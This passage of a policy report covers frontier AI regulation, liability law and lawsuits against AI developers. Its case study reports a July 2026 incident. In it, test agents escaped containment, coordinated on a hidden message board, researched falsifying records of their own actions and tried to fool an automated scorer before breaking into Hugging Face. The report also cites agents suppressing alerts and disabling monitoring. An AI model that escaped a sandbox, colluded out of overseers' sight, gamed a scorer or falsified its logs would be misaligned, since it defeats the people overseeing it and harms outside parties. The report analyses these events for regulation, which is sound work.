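| Independent checks of safety claims | The Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Reach of the Act disputed |
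| Safety evidence before release | Report to the AI Office, normally by the time of release |
| Mandatory incident reports | Required |
| A power to stop | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Stronger safeguards for irreversible release | No separate regime; open models with systemic risk have the same four duties |
| Liability and redress | The Act gives victims no compensation |
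| Protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law and a dedicated channel |

The first gap affects several of the others. If the UK Parliament gave officials the power to stop a model without saying what level of risk was unacceptable, the first company to receive an order would ask a court to decide. The EU has largely left developers to set that level.

Britain could go further than the EU in closing the gap on irreversible release. Safety evidence matters more before an open release than before a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights. The committee is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose cheap open-weight models could spread through the British economy even though the companies are outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could regulate British businesses that use such models, but it could do little about the original release.

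The committee doesn't think any single approach would be enough, and suggests that the UK may need five at once: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Some of these would help much more than others. For instance, the gang that used Acme's model to cause a blackout was already committing serious crimes under British law, so a new offence of misusing AI would probably not have deterred it. With targeted laws on access and incident reports, officials would have learned about Acme's model months earlier.

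### A duty to prevent harm

The proposed duty to prevent harm is the most relevant of the five to the choice between outcomes, capabilities and processes. Like an outcome-based rule, it tells developers what result to achieve and leaves them to work out how, but a regulator could enforce it before any harm occurs.

British law already has two models for such a duty. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public from risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In the early 1990s, prosecutors charged the Science Museum in London with failing to maintain its cooling towers, in which dangerous bacteria could grow. The museum argued that nobody had proved the bacteria reached the public. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 1993 because exposing people to a possible danger was enough to break the law.

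Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Inadequate procedures are not an offence under the Act if no bribery has happened.

Acme would be liable under a duty like the Science Museum's from August, when its staff began using, without proper precautions, a model they knew could attack power stations. It would not be liable under a duty like the Bribery Act's until December, after the blackout. Only the Bribery Act's duty is strictly outcome-based. The Science Museum's is closer to a process-based rule with an open-ended standard, and it is much more useful against disasters that a company could not pay for.

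The safety-at-work model can also be stricter than economists would like. British courts generally expect employers to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A court might therefore require the wasteful precaution from the earlier example, because its $80 million cost is not grossly disproportionate to the $50 million of expected harm it would prevent. So a duty to prevent harm is not necessarily lighter than a list of prescribed precautions. Some people will think it is right to err toward too much precaution when the harm is mass death.

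The main weakness of a duty to do what is reasonably practicable is its vagueness. Factory inspectors can compare one cooling tower with thousands of others, but a court judging a frontier developer would have very few companies to compare it with, and the engineers at those companies would disagree about what was practicable. Developers would need something like the EU's Code of Practice to tell in advance whether they were complying.

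British politicians often call this general approach "outcomes-focused", which can be confusing. The phrase usually means that a law sets goals instead of prescribing steps, and it doesn't mean waiting for harm. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes called for an "outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill" to replace what he described as a wait-and-see approach (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

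### Human rights and the developers' share of responsibility

The other major report of the autumn, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), came in September from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. It concentrates instead on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause. These harms mostly come from particular uses of AI, and many of them don't require a frontier model.

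One of the committee's findings does matter for frontier AI. The committee thinks developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often weaker and worse placed to find the problem. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm, which fits Shavell's point about who knows most about a risk. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports 20 recommendations, including due-diligence duties for both developers and the businesses that deploy AI.

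The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a dedicated AI Bill, a ban on the most dangerous uses and a new regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, argues that no country yet has an approach to AI that is "fit for purpose" and that a single regulator should set policy and enforce it. A regulator that handled both biased hiring software and models that might help build weapons would need two different kinds of expertise. Daily complaints about hiring software might also take up the time it needed for the weapons risks.

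### The case for waiting

Ministers have better reasons to hesitate than their critics sometimes admit. Most leading developers are American or Chinese. If Britain imposed heavy duties on its own, a company could delay releasing its models in Britain or stop sharing them with the AI Security Institute. It would have less to lose than in the EU, because Britain is a smaller market. An international agreement would avoid this problem if the United States and China joined it.

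Experts also disagree about what the law should prevent. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disputes about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A British law written in 2024 might well have relied on a compute threshold that some leading models now fall below. By waiting another year, Parliament could learn from the EU whether a regulator can act on a model before its release, and the only drawback for Britain would be the delay.

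The argument about growth is weaker. Narayan told the human rights committee, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that Britain will benefit from AI only if people trust it enough to use it. Byrne's committee says much the same in arguing for regulation. If both are right, some rules could help the economy, but neither has measured how much a law would increase trust or what it would cost developers.

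These reasons are much stronger against fixed capability limits and detailed safety standards, which Parliament could easily get wrong, than against a legal right for the institute to test models or a duty to report serious incidents. Testing and reporting would be useful even if the worst fears about AI are exaggerated, and would give ministers evidence they now have to ask companies for. Frontier developers are also unlikely to leave the British market over a five-day reporting deadline that many of them have already accepted in Europe.

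## Case study: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known cyber incident that unreleased models carried out on their own. It also lets us check the three kinds of rule against a real accident.

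### From a test to a break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to find out the most its models could do. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, did most of the damage. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

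The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents assigned these unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, but the agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared system that supplied them with software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

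The dates up to 25 July come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posts the first message to other agents |
| 26 May | Agents exploit a flaw to reach the internet; around then, an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test take control of the software store; an alarm goes off, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
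| 4–6 July | The store crashes; OpenAI finds the intrusion and rebuilds the store |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents reach the internet again within about a day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alarm leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
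| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 10 August | California legislators hold a hearing |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| Early September | News breaks that California's attorney general is investigating |
| 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
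| 14 October | Euronews reports EU information requests about the incident |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

### Who noticed, and what the agents damaged

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its own AI-based monitoring flagged, and it had told law enforcement by the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked their requests, so they used an open-weight Chinese model instead. Rules that require strict filters could therefore hamper defenders unless they also allow trusted users less restricted access.

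OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own computers set off an alarm that exposed the agents. OpenAI then found stolen Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files.

The damage was limited, and nobody was hurt. The agents ran code at 41 points in Hugging Face's data-processing system, copied four private code repositories and took credentials and some private data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

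OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal the answers. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they got them. According to METR, most attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive.

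METR's account is good evidence about the agents, because its investigators read reasoning that the agents apparently did not think to hide. But three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and they relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, though METR reports no important redactions beyond those it marked. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced its drafting. METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the public record of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes mostly from OpenAI.

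### When would a capability trigger have applied?

A rule that restricts the release of dangerous models would not have applied to the research model, because OpenAI never intended to release it. A rule triggered by test results would have applied too late, because the accident happened during the test. Both conclusions are inferences from how such rules work, but the facts behind them are undisputed.

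A compute threshold could have applied before training. SB 53 covers unreleased models, and OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether either model exceeded the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even if both did, that would only have triggered the law's duties, which did little about containment.

Regulators could also treat accidents as evidence of capability. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its research system, which is hard to do without considerable hacking skill. A law that tightened controls after such an event could have kept the tests from resuming on 7 July. But someone would have had to recognise what the event meant, and OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

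The incident also shows a limit of capability thresholds that better tests would not fix. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models could become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software setup of its public products. The models were equally skilled with and without this setup, so a threshold based only on skill would treat the two cases alike, although one was far more dangerous. Most developers' thresholds are also based on what a model could help a criminal do, and no criminal was involved in this incident.

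### Which process duties applied?

Process rules come closest to addressing what went wrong, but few clearly covered it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be.

| Duty | Rules in July 2026 | Was it met? | Fact or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | SB 53, as the developer's framework provides; EU AI Act | OpenAI was running such a test | The test is fact; whether it was adequate is a judgement |
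| Contain models during tests | SB 53 makes frameworks address risks from internal use but sets no standard for isolation; EU reach disputed | Containment failed repeatedly | The failure is fact; any breach of law is inference |
| Report to California | Only a few kinds of incident | A state official said the incident was below the threshold | The statement is fact; its legal correctness is open to argument |
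| Report to the EU | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Unclear | That a duty existed is Herbosch's legal view |

Whether California's SB 53 required a report was less clear than the official suggested. Arnold and Llerena agree that three of the law's four reporting categories require actual harm, such as an injury or over $1 billion in damage. That leaves the category for models that deceive their developer. In July, they thought the incident might meet parts of that definition but probably not the requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

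METR's later findings strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive. Agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether that counts as subverting a developer's "controls or monitoring". Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need a full investigation to answer such questions, when a report is meant to start that investigation. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or failed safeguards, whether or not anyone is harmed.

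A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference without a broader trigger. OpenAI told the public one day after it connected its agents to the 11–13 July attack, sooner than any of these laws would have required. The table applies three reporting periods to three possible starting points, assuming each law had been in force and had covered the event.

| Event that starts the clock | 72 hours (New York) | 5 days (EU code) | 15 days (California) |
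|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm, 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| OpenAI finds the takeover, 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack, 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

With the earlier starting points, the two shorter periods would have ended before the attack. Even then, a report would have helped only if an official had understood it and been able to intervene within days. OpenAI's own staff received the alarm on 27 June and let the test continue.

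Voluntary disclosure is an unreliable substitute. OpenAI came forward about the break-in after Hugging Face had announced it. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a disused German wiki to pass messages, and Mission Local credits Reuters with revealing that incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the European Commission later confirmed receiving a report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it.

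### What could liability have added?

The usual obstacles to a lawsuit were fairly small. OpenAI could pay damages, and investigators could trace the attack. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so it might have identified the source without a confession. This fits Weil and Arnold's optimism about tracing AI harms.

The damage was small compared with the danger. If the clean-up cost Hugging Face $10 million, an invented figure, a company of OpenAI's size would hardly notice the bill. Weil's proposal for extra damages after a near miss seems designed for such a case. If a court found a one-in-1,000 chance that a similar escape would have done $10 billion of harm, it could add $10 million to the award. But nobody knows whether the actual chance is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

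California's lawsuit, which seeks court-ordered changes as well as money, came 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. By then OpenAI had shut down the research model, rebuilt much of its test environment and paused frontier training. The suit can't have caused those changes, although fear of lawsuits may have contributed to them. A court could still compel evidence about OpenAI's decisions that METR had agreed not to examine. That prospect could make the next company less willing to let investigators in.

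### From one incident to a rate

The break-in proves that a frontier model can harm an outsider before release, and that a gap in California's law can leave the developer free not to report it. But a single accident can't establish how often rules prevent harm, because tests kept safe by good containment don't make the news. It also can't prove that SB 1047 or a stricter law would have prevented the break-in.

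The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants developers to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Neither count gives a failure rate without the number of tests. To compare companies or learn whether a new rule worked, regulators would need developers to report both the number of incidents and the number of tests.

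### Tests that need containment

The accident complicates the case for requiring capability evaluations. The conditions that make a test thorough, such as disabled safeguards and plenty of time, also make an escape more likely and more harmful. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. A law that required thorough testing but not containment could therefore increase the risk it was meant to reduce, and outside auditors would add to that risk by repeating the tests.

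The first escapes happened in ordinary training runs in May, so dropping the tests would not solve the problem. A containment duty would have to cover training as well as evaluation.

It would also have to be more than a checklist. OpenAI had given the hacking tests no direct internet access, so an inspector checking for that would probably have approved the setup, but the agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about. A better rule would make developers regularly try to break their own containment, watch what agents do, and stop a test when an agent crosses a boundary. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitoring after the break-in, when it already knew what to look for.

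OpenAI's pauses suggest that stopping is feasible. Axios reported the August pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also halted some internal work on Astra, its next model, until it had stronger security. The September pause came two months after the break-in and followed another failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. No frontier AI law specifically requires any of these measures, and OpenAI could drop them if a competitor pulled ahead.

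## Court cases and liability laws

A court could require OpenAI to keep safeguards it now maintains voluntarily. In November 2026 California asked for a court order changing how the company works. By then nine other states and dozens of private claimants had sued OpenAI over harm ChatGPT had allegedly done to users. Most of those claims concern suicide, delusions and violence by individuals, which frontier AI laws don't cover. They are still the best guide so far to how American courts would treat a developer after more serious harm.

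### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence case in the United States, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate. In a product liability case, the claimant can prove that the product was defective instead of proving a breach. Suppose the family of a patient who died in the blackout sues Acme, the imaginary developer whose model a criminal gang used to cut off the power.

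Acme never dealt with the patient, and courts hesitate to hold anyone responsible for a stranger's crime that they could not have foreseen. A federal court in Florida must decide a similar question about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and injured six. A victim's widow claims that the gunman had more than 200 exchanges with ChatGPT, and that it explained how his gun worked and when the student union was busiest (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Acme would find that defence harder to use, because its own tests in July had shown that the model could attack power stations.

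To prove a breach, the family would have to show that a careful developer would have done more than Acme did, and most of the evidence is in Acme's test reports and internal messages. American claimants can demand such documents, but often only after a judge has accepted that their claim is legally sound, so they need some facts before they can get the documents. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, it could draw on what insiders had already revealed. According to PPC Land, the state alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests of GPT-4o to about a week so that it could launch the model one day before Google announced a rival. A family suing a company whose insiders had revealed nothing would start with much less evidence.

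Proving a defect is also difficult. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, argue that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. That test suits a homework helper better than a model that can attack a power grid, because ordinary customers have no particular expectations about such a model. The think tank AEI also points to a dispute over whether a chatbot is a product or a service that delivers speech. If it is a service, strict product liability may not apply, and the family would have to prove negligence instead.

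Acme's best defence would be to dispute causation. If the gang could have done the same with a rival's model, or with one that anyone can download, Acme can argue that its model made no difference. In the suicide cases, OpenAI is likely to argue that the people who died were in crisis long before they started using ChatGPT.

Even a claimant who proves all this may not be compensated, because American courts generally don't award businesses damages for lost income alone when someone's negligence has not injured them or damaged their property. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost trade after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Shops that closed for a week because of Acme's model would probably get nothing, so Acme might pay for only part of the losses from a $10 billion blackout even if it lost every case.

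Developers may also have a constitutional defence. AEI thinks the ultimate issue may be whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, because it would probably defeat most of the claims if it did. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the start-up Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed the point, and the widow in the Florida State case now has to argue it again.

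### California v. OpenAI

California's case over the Hugging Face break-in avoids several of these problems. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Traditional examples are blocking a road and polluting a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices qualify because they could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

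A pure outcome-based rule would make OpenAI pay for what happened to Hugging Face, which was fairly minor, but Bonta wants the court to act on the risk of something worse. California is asking for changes to the company's practices and for the profits it made from risky ones. It also wants civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). If the court agreed to all of this, it would be setting process-based rules for one company.

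Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In California, local governments used it to make paint companies help pay for removing lead paint from old houses. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it did not think nuisance law covered the sale of a lawful product. California's precedent helps Bonta, but the lead-paint case took 19 years, from 2000 to a $305 million settlement in 2019. OpenAI can argue that one break-in with limited damage did not interfere with any public right, and that the company has since fixed what went wrong. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta's answer that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security.

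The state also alleges deception under its Unfair Competition Law, comparing OpenAI's promises about safety with its conduct. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Boone notes that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its report a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. The state would have had less evidence against a developer that had kept quiet, so cases like this may discourage the voluntary reports that regulators rely on. A law requiring every developer to report would reduce that problem.

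OpenAI complains that the state has singled it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. This is a weak legal defence, since a company isn't excused for being careless just because its competitors are too. But it is a fair criticism of making rules through lawsuits, because an order against OpenAI would not bind Google or Anthropic.

### The consumer-protection suits

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims: four for deceptive or unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraud, and one for public nuisance. Florida also wants chief executive Sam Altman to pay personally. Making him pay would do little to solve the judgment-proof problem, since no individual could cover the damage from a catastrophe, but executives couldn't treat payments from their own money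 as a cost of doing business.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) traces their approach to a case in which New Mexico accused Meta of falsely telling the public that its social networks were safe for children. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties and a judge added $567 million in August 2026. The states mainly have to show that OpenAI misled people about its product, which is easier than proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

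Per-violation penalties can also add up to far more than the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation and says that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted each of 20,000 children as one violation, the penalty could reach $200 million.

These suits are mostly about children, but they also cover frontier risks. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that all eight states raised concerns about rogue agents and that Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. This would be a very strict capability-based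 rule. A state judge would have to decide which models count as self-improving and what would prove them aligned, with no statute to go by and little agreement among researchers. Judges usually avoid orders they can't supervise, so this one seems unlikely to be granted.

A rule against deception also has an obvious gap. A company that makes no promises about safety can't break them.

### Private suits and their pace

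*8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, unofficially counts around 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI. The table lists the main cases against AI developers over harm to people, with California's for comparison.

| Case | Harm | Suit | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character.AI and Google | Suicide of a 14-year-old, February 2024 | October 2024 | Settled January 2026, 22 months after the death |
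| Raine v. OpenAI | Suicide of a 16-year-old, April 2025 | August 2025 | Pending, 20 months after the death |
| Joshi v. OpenAI | Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | May 2026 | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Various harms to users | June 2026 | Pending |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Various harms to users | October 2026 | Pending |
| California v. OpenAI | Break-in, July 2026 | November 2026 | Pending |

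The first group of settlements includes the Garcia agreement, which JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) calls a landmark. Levine's *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential and that the companies admitted nothing. Other developers therefore learned neither how much a death might cost them nor which precautions would have protected them. Fortune (2026) explains that Google was a defendant because lawyers argued that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while they worked at Google. If courts accepted that theory, a developer might have to pay damages over a product it had refused to release.

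In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 13 other suits against OpenAI so that the parties could share evidence, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported. By December the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Grouping is efficient, especially when one company holds all the important documents, but it can delay the first trial.

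Much of the early argument has been about where to hold a trial. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a man with paranoid delusions, killed his mother and then himself. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and hers sued in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the case because of the overlap. Courthouse News reports that the judge refused and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. The ruling did not decide who was responsible for the deaths.

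### Have the lawsuits changed what developers do?

Developers have changed their products after being sued, but none of the changes clearly resulted from a damages award or a court order. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued and long before any trial. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta had talked to Altman about the suit and was "encouraged" by the company's response. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, while it was still fighting the Garcia case and Congress was considering a ban on such chatbots for minors.

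Two explanations fit this timing. Shavell's economic model predicts that companies will act before a court makes them, because they expect to pay damages. But bad publicity might have had the same effect without any lawsuit. In April 2025, four months before the Raine suit, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o within days because users complained that it flattered them too much. There are too few cases to separate these effects. The lawsuits probably contributed at least by getting chat transcripts into the news, since the families' complaints quoted what ChatGPT had written to people shortly before they died.

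The largest known payment by an AI developer had an even weaker effect on conduct. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books it had downloaded, but it had already begun buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued. The case shows that courts can extract a lot of money from a developer when the harm is easy to count, here about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, though few catastrophic risks are that easy to count.

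None of these changes concerned weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The closest example is OpenAI's response to the break-in, but OpenAI had made its main changes before California sued.

### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed two liability laws in September 2022, but the EU adopted only one. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing under national laws that require proof of fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

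The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. It classes software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or over the internet, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. European courts therefore won't need to argue over whether software is a product or a service, as American courts have.

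Liability under the directive is strict, but the victim must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. To apply this test to a general-purpose model, a judge may ask what safeguards other developers use, which is similar to asking whether the developer was careful.

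The bigger change is in how victims can prove their case. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

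So the family of a European patient who died in Acme's blackout could get Acme's test results without relying on a leak. The gang's part in the attack would not reduce Acme's liability if a defect in the model had also contributed. But the family would still have to convince the court that the model was defective because criminals could bypass its safeguards with prompts, and courts may take years to agree on how strong safeguards must be. If judges decide that the AI Act's process-based duties on risk and security count as mandatory safety rules, a breach of those duties would make the family's case much easier.

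The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, though national laws may. Hugging Face could not have used it even if the break-in had happened in 2027, because companies can't claim under it and OpenAI never put the research model on the market.

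Two exceptions matter for frontier AI. The first protects developers who supply free, open-source software outside any commercial activity. The second lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can drop this defence. The defence could leave people harmed by an AI's unforeseen dangerous abilities without compensation, and such abilities are a main reason for having frontier rules. For larger disasters, the new law is tougher than the old one because it no longer lets countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million.

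### American liability bills

A model bill from July 2026 goes much further for the largest disasters. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, proposes strict liability when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does over $1 billion of property damage. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The group argues that they can't, because a few companies hold the evidence and victims have no access to it.

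The bill treats frontier AI as "ultra-hazardous", like blasting or storing explosives, but only when it causes a catastrophe. This is slightly circular, because the law normally classifies an activity as unusually dangerous before anything goes wrong. In practice, a developer whose model never causes a catastrophe has no new duties.

Several provisions would make it harder for developers to avoid liability. A company could not argue in its defense that its model had acted on its own, as a model did at Hugging Face. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect full damages from any one of them. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those involving modified versions. Contracts that make smaller businesses cover a frontier developer's liability would be void.

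The bill's weak point is its definitions. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a developer would not be strictly liable if a model trained with less compute caused the same catastrophe. The bill counts harm from a single event or over any 12 months. The 12-month period makes sense for a series of small cyberattacks with the same model, but it could also count 100 separate suicides in a year as a "catastrophe", and judges would face long arguments about which deaths to include.

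Congress has milder proposals. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective ones. In October 2026 a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. The Trump administration has not endorsed these plans, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has ruled out a "liability shield" for AI companies.

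### Harms that lawsuits can and can't deal with

The best argument for liability, as the chatbot cases show, is that lawmakers don't have to predict what will go wrong or which precautions will work. California's SB 53 doesn't apply to a single teenager's suicide, but the Raine family could still sue under ordinary law that had never mentioned chatbots. A company that must pay for damage also has a reason to look for flaws that no list of precautions covers, such as the one that let OpenAI's agents escape.

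Lawsuits are much weaker against rare disasters. Companies learn what courts expect through a series of judgments, but lawsuits over the first deaths linked to chatbots have so far produced confidential settlements and procedural rulings. The Garcia case took 22 months from death to settlement. At the recent rate of growth, the compute used in the largest training run increases about sixteenfold in that time, so a precedent may concern a kind of model that developers no longer make.

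Very large claims may exceed what even a leading developer can pay. The post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World argues that any lawyer looking at OpenAI's cases would consider what would happen in a bankruptcy, and compares them with the claims that Johnson & Johnson's baby powder caused cancer. Johnson & Johnson moved its liabilities to a new subsidiary, which then filed for bankruptcy. American courts rejected this three times, but the attempts delayed victims' claims for years. If a profitable company with a century of earnings tried this over several billion dollars, an AI developer facing a claim for trillions would surely try something similar.

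Strict liability doesn't help people who can't identify the model that harmed them, for instance because attackers ran a downloaded copy offline. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, plaintiffs don't have to prove what a developer did wrong, but they still have to prove that the developer's model was involved.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have responded to these uncertainties partly by refusing to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage involving generative AI from general business policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. One of WR Berkley's clauses would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged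 use" of AI.

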